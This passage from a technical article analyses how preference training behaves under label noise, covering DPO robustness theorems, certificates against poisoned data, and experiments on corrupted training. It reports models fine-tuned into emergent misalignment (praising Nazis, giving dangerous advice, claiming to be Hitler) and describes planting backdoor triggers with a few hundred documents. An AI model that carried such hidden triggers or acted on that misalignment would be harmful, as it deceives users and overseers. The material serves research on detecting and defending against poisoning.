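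$$\hat\ell(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(z)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

The second form follows from $\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+z$, so the correction only adds a linear term and the loss stays convex in $z$. The loss is not convex in the weights of a neural network, because $z$ is a non-linear function of them.

Because of the linear term, the corrected loss on a single example has no lower limit. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ it is $\ell(z)-2z$, which is about $-20$ at $z=10$. If several annotators label the same pair and a fraction $q$ choose $a$, the average corrected loss is bounded below only when $q$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. With one label per pair, $q$ is always 0 or 1. A model flexible enough to set each margin separately can therefore push the training loss towards minus infinity, in which case neither $F^*$ nor a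 PL constant exists. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this by limiting the size of the weights.

A common alternative, conservative DPO, uses $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(z)+\varepsilon\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+\varepsilon z$, so its linear term has the opposite sign. It has a finite minimiser at $z=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, but its average over the label flips does not equal the clean loss.

The correction also needs the right flip rate. If the true rate is $\varepsilon$ and the loss uses $\varepsilon'$, the average over the flips is

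$$\ell(z)+\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'}\,z.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\varepsilon'=0.4$, this is $\ell(z)-\tfrac12z$, which again has no lower bound. If the errors are systematic, the corrected loss pushes the model towards the wrong answers more strongly than ordinary DPO does.

### What the robust DPO theorem guarantees

The main theorem is strongest for log-linear policies, such as a language model in which only the last layer is trained. The score of a response is $\theta\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The normalising constants cancel in the margin, so $z$ is linear in $\theta$ and the corrected loss is convex in $\theta$ as well.

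Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the corrected loss on $n$ noisy pairs, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the ideal policy. If the pairs' feature differences cover every direction, then with high probability

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}\,\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences, $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the margins that the weight limit allows, and $C$ does not depend on the noise. The reward lost by using $\hat\theta$ has a bound with the same factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ if the starting model's responses also cover the feature space.

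This is the distance bound $\delta/\mu$ in another form. The Hessian of the corrected loss is the average of $\beta^2\sigma'(z)\,xx^\top$ over the feature differences $x$, so the loss is strongly convex with $\mu\ge\beta^2\gamma\lambda_{\min}$. The added linear term does not affect the Hessian. The flips contribute a gradient error with mean zero. The correction magnifies this error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and averaging over $n$ pairs reduces it. Reaching the same accuracy as on clean data takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

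The theorem is useful for estimating the relative effect of noise, but its absolute numbers are far too large. If scores can reach 10 in size and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is about 0.018. Suppose $d=4{,}096$ and the coverage factor is also 4,096, which Chowdhury and colleagues regard as a reasonable order of magnitude. With the unknown constants set to 1, getting within 0.1 of the optimal reward then requires about $5\times10^{14}$ clean pairs.

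Chowdhury and colleagues also state the theorem for neural networks, but the bound then has a second term that depends on the network's second derivatives and does not shrink with more data. The bound is also for the global minimiser of the corrected loss, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent finds it.

The experiments train ordinary networks, so they test the method outside the conditions under which its error is proven to vanish. With 40% of labels flipped in a task of writing positive film reviews, GPT-2 Large had a mean reward of 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. These flips were independent and their rate was known, as the theorem assumes. The rate was unknown for human preference data, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and used the one that worked best for robust DPO in both robust and conservative DPO, which gives their own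 method an advantage in that comparison.

### Stopping early

Im and Li assume nothing about a minimiser but much more about the data. In their model, a prompt's final hidden state is a vector of length 1. These vectors cluster by the right answer, for example around one direction for "yes" and another for "no". Training keeps the vectors fixed, changes only the output layer, and stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value.

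Over such a short run, the boundary between the two answers hardly turns from its initial direction, which is set by the difference between the average "yes" vector and the average "no" vector in the training data. Random flips mix the two groups and shrink this difference by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, but on average they do not change its direction. With $N$ examples, sampling adds an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The boundary is therefore accurate as long as $1-2\varepsilon$ is much larger than $1/\sqrt N$, so the number of examples needed again grows like $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

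The theorem makes this precise. Let $\kappa$ measure how tightly the vectors cluster, scaled by their dimension $d$. With high probability, the trained model ranks at most a fraction

$$C\exp\left(-\frac{d\kappa^2}{5(2+\kappa)}\right)$$

of new pairs wrongly, for every flip rate up to $\tfrac12-O\big(\tfrac{2+\kappa}{\kappa}\sqrt{\log N/N}\big)$. The result covers DPO and several related losses. A version of it covers annotators who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality.

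The formal statement in the appendix applies to very few datasets. If $2\varphi$ is the angle between the two cluster directions, the statement requires $\cos\varphi<\tfrac15$ and $\tan\varphi\le\sqrt{\log N}$. The first condition means the directions must be at least 157 degrees apart and $\tan\varphi$ must be larger than $\sqrt{24}$, so the second requires $N>e^{24}$, or about 26 billion examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, Im and Li report vectors of length about 140 and, for the better separated of two datasets, a distance of 18 between the cluster centres. If both figures use the same scale, the angle between the directions is about 8 degrees.

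Still, the experiments show the pattern the argument predicts. Im and Li trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an AI's dispositions, with answers of at most six tokens and flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on the better separated dataset (willingness to make acausal trades) than on the other (desire to remove safety precautions). An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both datasets more widely and was more robust, while a model with 3 billion weights separated them less and was less robust. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only two datasets and three related models, and separation could be a proxy for how well each model could already do the task.

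Ranking a pair correctly is also a weak guarantee about what the model writes, because the margin compares the model with its starting point. If training raises the probability of a good response from 1% to 2% and leaves a bad one at 50%, the margin is positive and the error is zero, but the model still gives the bad response 25 times as often.

### Worst-case annotators

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) allows systematic errors, which random flips exclude. For each pair of responses, the observed preference probability may differ from the true one by up to $\rho$, in whichever direction increases the loss. The expected loss on a pair with margin $z$ is $p\,\ell(z)+(1-p)\,\ell(-z)$, which changes with $p$ at the rate $-z$. The worst case therefore lies at one end of the allowed range and adds exactly $\rho|z|$. Minimising the worst-case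 loss amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of $\rho$ times the average absolute margin.

On a fixed dataset this penalty is convex for a log-linear policy, but convexity fails in the online training that Li and colleagues study, where the model generates the responses that annotators compare. In their example there are two possible responses, and the policy gives the first with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. Two samples differ with probability $2\sigma(\theta)\sigma(-\theta)$, so for $\beta=1$ the penalty is proportional to $2|\theta|\sigma(\theta)\sigma(-\theta)$. This is 0 at $\theta=0$, 0.39 at $\theta=1$ and 0.42 at $\theta=2$. A convex function with the same values at 0 and 2 would be at most 0.21 at $\theta=1$.

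Li and colleagues note that earlier analyses of preference training often assumed PL-type conditions. They assume instead that the ordinary part of the loss is smooth and that the weights stay in a bounded set. Their theorem guarantees that after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, a randomly chosen iterate lies close to an approximate stationary point, where the expected squared gradient norm is at most $\epsilon$. For a gradient norm of 0.01, $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ and the bound is $10^8$ steps, ignoring constants. The main text reports no experiments. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise guarantees, with high probability, only a small gradient at some iterate.

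In the same two-response example, gradient descent can reach a stationary point where the policy is poor. Suppose annotators prefer the first response 90% of the time and $\theta$ is restricted to the interval from $-10$ to 10. Two identical samples always contribute a loss of 0.693, so the loss approaches this value as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, whichever response it favours. The loss peaks at about 0.96 near $\theta=-1.8$. Gradient descent from $\theta=-3$ moves away from the peak and ends at $-10$, where the policy gives the worse response more than 99.99% of the time. This endpoint is a stationary point of the restricted problem with a loss of 0.69, while the lowest achievable loss is 0.58. The robustness penalty does not prevent this outcome, because it also decreases towards $\theta=-10$.

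### A PL theorem for preference training

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) explicitly proves PL for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning on a combination of several rewards. The condition applies to the combined reward $V$, with the gap to the highest achievable reward in place of the loss gap. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and each prompt has a single best response, that token probabilities do not reach 1 while the policy is still suboptimal, and that the gradient contributions of the tokens in a good response point in similar enough directions to reinforce each other. The paper describes the last assumption as stronger and model-dependent.

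The two-response policy shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose the first response earns 1 and the second earns 0, so that $V=\sigma(\theta)=p$. The PL ratio is then $\tfrac12p^2(1-p)$. It is 0.0625 at $p=\tfrac12$, but only about 0.00002 at $\theta=-5$, where the policy almost never produces the first response. Keeping $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9 gives $\mu=0.0045$. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can keep $p$ in such a range, but the penalty also determines how small $\mu$ is.

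The theorem concerns correct rewards. Applying the perturbation bound would also require a limit on how much wrong labels change $\nabla V$ and a value for $\mu$ in a real model.

| Result | Label errors allowed | What is limited | Weights the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | independent flips at a known rate | distance to the ideal weights and lost reward, at the global minimiser | last layer; in full networks an error remains however much data there is |
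| Im and Li | independent flips, or more errors on close pairs | share of new pairs ranked wrongly after short training | output layer |
| Li and colleagues | any error up to $\rho$ in each preference probability | gradient near a random iterate | log-linear policy |
| *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* | none | reward gap, in terms of the gradient | any policy whose token gradients align |

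None of these results shows that training all the weights of a network on noisy preferences reaches a low loss. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) proves that algorithms with good statistical error rates exist for corrupted preferences, but it does not show that gradient descent on a network is one of them.

### Certificates that do not depend on the loss

A certificate is a proof that no change to the data within a stated limit alters a given output. Three kinds of certificate need neither convexity nor PL, because the methods that produce them either change the training procedure or track its computations directly.

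The simplest guarantee comes from voting. A rule splits the training data into disjoint parts, assigning each example independently of the others. One model is trained on each part with a fixed random seed, and the models vote. Adding or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote on whether to refuse a request, and 62 refuse while 38 comply. If 11 votes change, the decision still holds by 51 to 49, so no 11 additions or deletions can reverse it. Twelve could produce a tie. Editing an example counts as a deletion plus an addition, so the guarantee covers five edits.

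Eleven examples are only 0.011% of a dataset of 100,000. Withstanding 1,000 additions would take more than 2,000 models even if the vote were unanimous, each trained on about 50 examples. Total training compute need not rise, since each model is trained on less data, but answering each query requires running all the models. The method also needs a fixed set of answers to vote on, and if all the models start from one pretrained model, the certificate does not cover the pretraining data. Levine and Feizi, who introduced this method for neural networks in 2020, tested it on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they certified half of the test images against nine added or deleted training images. Later work applied voting to text classifiers built on BERT.

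Differential privacy limits the influence of each record by adding randomness to training. A training procedure has privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ (here not a flip rate) if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Changing $k$ records applies this factor up to $k$ times, so the probability grows by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If training on clean data produces a harmful model with probability 0.001 and $\varepsilon=1$, three altered records can raise this probability to at most about 0.02, and six to at most about 0.40. With seven, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. The 0.001 is a probability over repeated training runs, so testing a single trained model does not establish it.

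The standard method shortens every example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise to each step. This enforces the gradient bound $B$ that the perturbation bound assumes. The noise lowers accuracy, and compensating for that requires large batches and more computation. Of the three methods, this one has been used on the largest models. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, privately from scratch in 2025, and Tang and colleagues privately fine-tuned a model with 66 billion weights in 2024. VaultGemma has $\varepsilon\le2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, apart from a tiny additional failure probability. At that level, a probability of 0.001 could rise to 0.40 after three altered sequences, and after four the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability.

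The third approach computes, at every training step, an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have under any allowed alteration. After training, one checks whether any weights inside the intervals would change the output. This certifies ordinary training without extra noise or extra models, and each step takes only a few times as much computation as usual. However, the intervals can grow even when the true range of the weights shrinks. Take the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$ with step size 0.1. Gradient descent shrinks the distance between any two starting values of $w$ by 10% per step. Interval arithmetic lets the weight and its gradient vary independently, so it combines the largest weight with the smallest gradient and widens the interval by 10% per step. After 100 steps the interval is about 14,000 times as wide as at the start, although the true range has almost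 vanished. Tighter methods slow this growth but do not remove it. Sosnin and colleagues developed such bounds for gradient-based training in 2024 and applied them to small networks and to the last layers of a pretrained one.

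## What happens when language models are trained on corrupted data

The perturbation bound and the certificates establish little about ordinary language-model training on bad data, so the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers have flipped preference labels at random, added a few hundred targeted documents to pretraining text, and fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful examples. In some cases 10% corruption did barely measurable damage, while in others 0.00016% was enough to cause a reliable hidden failure. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without specifying what changed in training, which behaviour was measured, and which inputs were used.

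### What a robustness claim must specify

A training setup includes the dataset, the architecture and the initial weights. Under a general definition, a property of the trained model is robust to a perturbation of this setup if the property stays approximately the same after the perturbation. Testing this requires specifying which perturbations count and what "approximately" means.

Let $A(D,s)$ be the model that results from training on data $D$ with random seed $s$, and let $q(A,x)$ be the probability that model $A$ shows some bad behaviour on input $x$. A testable claim then has the form

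$$q(A(D',s),x)\le q(A(D,s),x)+\tau,$$

with a stated tolerance $\tau$, a stated set of altered datasets $D'$ and a stated share of seeds. The claim must also say whether the inequality holds on average over a set of inputs or for every input in it, because an average can hide rare failures. A claim about 1% of labels flipped at random is much weaker than a claim about every possible alteration of 1% of the data.

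The PL bound fits this form if the clean training loss replaces $q$. The alteration is then a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong examples, and the tolerance is $\delta^2/(2\mu)$.

A much broader claim about robustness is common in discussions of AI alignment. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. He argues that even if such a system knew its overseer's preferences only approximately, it would know that the overseer wants the approximation to improve, and so would build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Small errors would then shrink over time, so corrigibility would have "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

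In optimisation, a minimiser's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which gradient descent converges to it. Christiano uses the term for a set of possible preferences, within which a system moves through its own efforts to correct itself or design successors. He gives no loss function, rate or radius, describes the argument as "not at all formal", and grants that some small perturbations lead out of the basin. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* interprets the idea as an abstract picture of engineers who test a design, find problems and fix them, which has even less to do with a training loss.

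Corrupted data move the minimiser of the loss, so a theorem about basins in weight space would not establish robustness to corruption either. In the earlier example, where 5% of "yes" labels are flipped to "no", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. A broader basin would only mean that training reaches 0.95 from more starting points.

### Random errors in preference labels

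In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) sampled pairs of responses from T5-Large, a language model with 770 million weights, and used a reward model with 11 billion weights to label the better response in each pair. They then corrupted up to 50% of the labels, trained T5-Large with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of the starting model. They tested summarisation and dialogue, with 5 to 10 seeds per setting.

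The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's response beats the starting model's. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above one half at 45% noise but fell below that at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

The damage is therefore not proportional to the noise, but it has no sharp threshold either. The theory of random flips predicts a similar curve, in which the error in the learned weights grows like $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Relative to clean labels, this factor is 1.25 at 10% noise, 1.67 at 20%, 2.5 at 30% and 5 at 40%. The step from 30% to 40% adds ten times as much as the step from 0 to 10%. The agreement is only qualitative, because win rate and distance between weights are different quantities.

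The worst-case bound is too loose to test here. With the illustrative values $B=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, it limits the excess loss to 2 nats at 10% noise and 18 nats at 30%, both above the DPO loss of 0.693 nats before training begins.

Gao and colleagues also tried errors that fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, and these did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same rate. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally did not reduce the harm and sometimes lowered the win rate further. The same reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results, so the experiment measures only agreement with that model.

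*CompassDPO* (2026) reports results for safety labels on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, trained on about 27,000 preference pairs. The table shows the results for ordinary DPO. Two automatic judges, MD-Judge and Nemotron, classified the responses as safe or unsafe.

| Training | Win rate | Unsafe according to MD-Judge | Unsafe according to Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | 40.2% | 73.3% | 26.9% |
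| DPO, no flips | 44.2% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| DPO, 10% flipped | 45.1% | 60.8% | 17.4% |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 43.2% | 66.3% | 23.9% |
| DPO, 30% flipped | 41.8% | 69.1% | 25.2% |

As measured by MD-Judge, DPO reduced unsafe responses by 16 percentage points with no labels flipped, but by only 4 with 30% flipped. With 10% flipped, the other two measures improved slightly, which may be chance, since the table has no error bars. The judges' estimates of how often the same model is unsafe also differ by a factor of three. The choice of training loss had a larger effect than the flipped labels. With Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, MD-Judge classified 17% of responses as unsafe with no labels flipped and 32% with 30% flipped.

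Neither experiment measured how far the solution moved, but *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does so on simulated data, where the true weights $\theta^*$ are known and the margin is linear in the weights. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, the relative error $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|/\|\theta^*\|$ averaged 0.63 for DPO, compared with 0.16 for training on the correct labels. Flips that depended on an irrelevant feature gave almost the same relative error, 0.67, but a larger error in direction. The average angle between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ was 0.59 with these flips, 0.38 with random flips and about 0.15 with correct labels.

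Robust DPO cut the relative error under random flips from 0.63 to 0.41 but left both angles practically unchanged. The correction therefore improved the length of the weight vector but not its direction, and in a linear model the direction alone determines which response ranks higher. Flips that depend on the example also hurt real language models. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), ordinary DPO and the related method SimPO lost performance faster than methods designed for noisy labels.

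How performance changes as label noise increases depends on both the data and the measure. In Im and Li's experiments, accuracy on the less well separated dataset soon began to fall almost linearly as the flip rate rose. For one training method in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose slightly with label noise, while the win rate of the model's own responses tended to fall.

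Noise may do less harm in reinforcement learning where an automatic checker scores each answer. The results of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) are consistent with an earlier prediction that noisy rewards mainly slow learning, as long as they still favour correct answers. But the paper also cites a 2026 rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, who found that noise reduces performance.

### A few hundred targeted documents

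A small number of documents that all teach the same response to the same unusual phrase is enough to train a model to give that response, because they push the model in one direction, whereas random errors partly cancel. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They placed 100, 250 or 500 such documents in the training text and tested whether the models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase.

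The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. It counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 50, and the observed increases exceeded 200. Without the trigger, the text stayed coherent. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

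If the effect were proportional to the contamination rate, it would have been about 22 times weaker in the largest model. But that comparison changes the model along with the rate, and a larger model could have a smaller PL constant. Two further experiments kept the model fixed. Souly and colleagues varied the contamination rate from 0.1% to 5% in a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, using a trigger that switched the output from English to German. The trigger's success depended mainly on how many altered documents the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included some examples that complied when a trigger phrase was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

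The linear model with two weights shows how the number of bad examples can matter more than their share. Its clean examples have input $(1,1)$ and target 1, and the bad example has input $(1,0)$ and target 5. Suppose stochastic gradient descent uses one example at a time with step size $\tfrac12$ and has reached weights $(a,b)=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. A step on the bad example halves its error, and the next clean step undoes half of that improvement while restoring $a+b=1$. Further clean examples change nothing, because their error is already zero. Each visit to the bad example, together with the clean steps that follow, therefore multiplies its error by 0.75, whether there are ten or ten million of those clean steps. After ten such rounds, the prediction for $(1,0)$ is 4.75 and the clean loss is still zero.

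A model can fail on a rare trigger and still satisfy a valid bound on its average loss. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the failure adds nothing to the clean loss. The altered documents barely affect the average training loss either. At a loss of 12 nats per token, roughly that of a uniform guess among 200,000 tokens, they would add 0.00002 nats to the largest model's average.

The distance bound is harder to reconcile with the results, because it can apply to every input. If the only wrong examples are ones added to the clean data, it limits the change in any output's log-probability to about $\varepsilon B^2/\mu$. Turning a rare output into the usual one changes its log-probability by at least 1 nat. At $\varepsilon=0.0000016$, the bound allows a change that large only if $B^2/\mu$ is above 600,000, compared with 100 for the illustrative values $B=1$ and $\mu=0.01$. Either $B^2/\mu$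 is thousands of times larger for these models than in that illustration, or another premise fails, such as the requirement that the noisy run end near the solution that clean training would have found.

Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching behaviour in Pythia. The same training would have no effect in the two-weight model, so the clean loss, or something else in the training procedure, must have changed the weights that produce the behaviour in the real network. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive.

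### Narrow harmful fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks where every answer contained insecure code and no warning. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Since all the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only a small share were.

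Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They trained at least three models with different seeds for each proportion. They asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. In a second test, they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

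| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With ordinary prompts, misalignment seems to have a threshold above 90% insecure code. With the code format, most of the misalignment is present at 20%, and 4.5 times as much insecure code increases it by only 12% in GPT-4o and 39% in GPT-4.1. Some was visible even at 5%. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. They also found that misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 depends on the prompt.

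Part of the apparent threshold may come from the scoring. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual rule, in which a judge model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If alignment scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, lowering the mean from 80 to 65 raises the share below 30 only from 0.04% to 1%, while lowering it again to 50 raises the share to 9%. A steady decline in mean alignment can therefore look like a sudden onset of misalignment. Reporting the whole distribution would avoid this problem, but it would not explain the large difference between the two prompts.

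Standard tests can miss the problem completely. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes, some of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed "a road trip" to "a fishing trip" in a question about boredom. Averaging results over ordinary inputs hides this behaviour, much as it would hide the effect of a planted trigger, although no one designed the word "fishing" to be one.

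In several cases, harmful training data had little effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) finds that training Qwen2.5 on insecure code produced no measurable broad misalignment, while the rate was 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for extreme sports advice. Insecure code was the least openly harmful of the four and extreme sports advice the most, so obvious harmfulness does not predict the effect. Further training can also remove most of this misalignment. After training on 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o models previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, even with the code format.

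The effect of corrupted data depends on its type and on the specific examples within that type, as well as on the amount. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, that the worst ones depend on the model, and that approximate influence functions can find them. The contamination rate does not capture these differences, because it limits only the length of the gradient error, not its direction. At a rate of 20%, with $B=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, the bound allows 8 nats of excess loss, so it is compatible with both the null result on Qwen2.5 and the strong effect in GPT-4.1.

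### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the corrupted run with a clean run that uses the same initial weights and order of examples but has correct versions of the altered examples. *PLC-DPO* (2026) partly follows this design, comparing models trained with 5% to 30% of the labels flipped against a DPO model trained on the original labels. For insecure code, the natural control is secure code written for the same tasks. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment, which rules out training on code alone as the cause.

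The "clean" data may already contain errors. If 25% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and an experimenter flips a random 30% of all labels, the error rate rises from 25% to 40%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. A chart labelled 0 to 30% would then describe training data whose actual error rate ran from 25% to 40%. Inspecting the labels cannot reveal all the existing errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if correct and flipped labels are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knows the true margin $d$ has at least a $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ probability of misjudging whether a single label is flipped. For a pair on which annotators agree 90% of the time, this minimum is 10%.

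The experiment should vary the number of bad examples separately from their share, since either may determine the effect. It also needs enough seeds to reveal a failure that appears only in some runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten GPT-4.1 models on data that can teach a model to identify as Hitler, with an added instruction meant to suppress this. When they later prompted the models with a loosely similar instruction, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. If half of all runs have such a failure, an experiment with three seeds has a one-in-eight chance of missing it.

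Tests should include ordinary prompts, prompts that resemble the altered data and prompts chosen to cause the worst behaviour. If none of 800 independent answers to ordinary prompts is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Searching for an unknown trigger is much harder. Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to the trigger usually left the model's behaviour normal, so testing similar phrases gives little guidance in finding it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{14}$ possible three-token phrases. Researchers can plant triggers to measure how vulnerable a training method is, but this does not show that a particular finished model has no trigger.

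To test the perturbation bound itself, one must also measure its premises. At the noisy solution $\hat\theta$, one can estimate the clean gradient directly, using two independent batches to remove the bias from noise. This includes the effect of incomplete convergence and makes it unnecessary to estimate $B$. Continuing to train from $\hat\theta$ on the clean data, as in the earlier proposal for testing the distance bound, then gives a limit on $\mu$. If the clean loss falls by $\Delta$, the gap at $\hat\theta$ was at least $\Delta$, and the PL inequality implies

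$$\mu\le\frac{\|\nabla F(\hat\theta)\|^2}{2\Delta}.$$

If the gradient norm is 0.1 and the loss then falls by 0.5 nats, $\mu$ can be at most 0.01. This upper bound can show that a claimed PL constant is too large, but it cannot confirm one. The theorem does not cover a run if the weights leave the region where PL is claimed to hold.

A claimed value of $\mu$ and the measured gradient together give a bound on excess loss that one can compare with the outcome. If the bound is 18 nats, no plausible result could contradict it. If it is 0.01 nats and the paired clean run ends 0.1 nats lower on the clean data, at least one premise is false.
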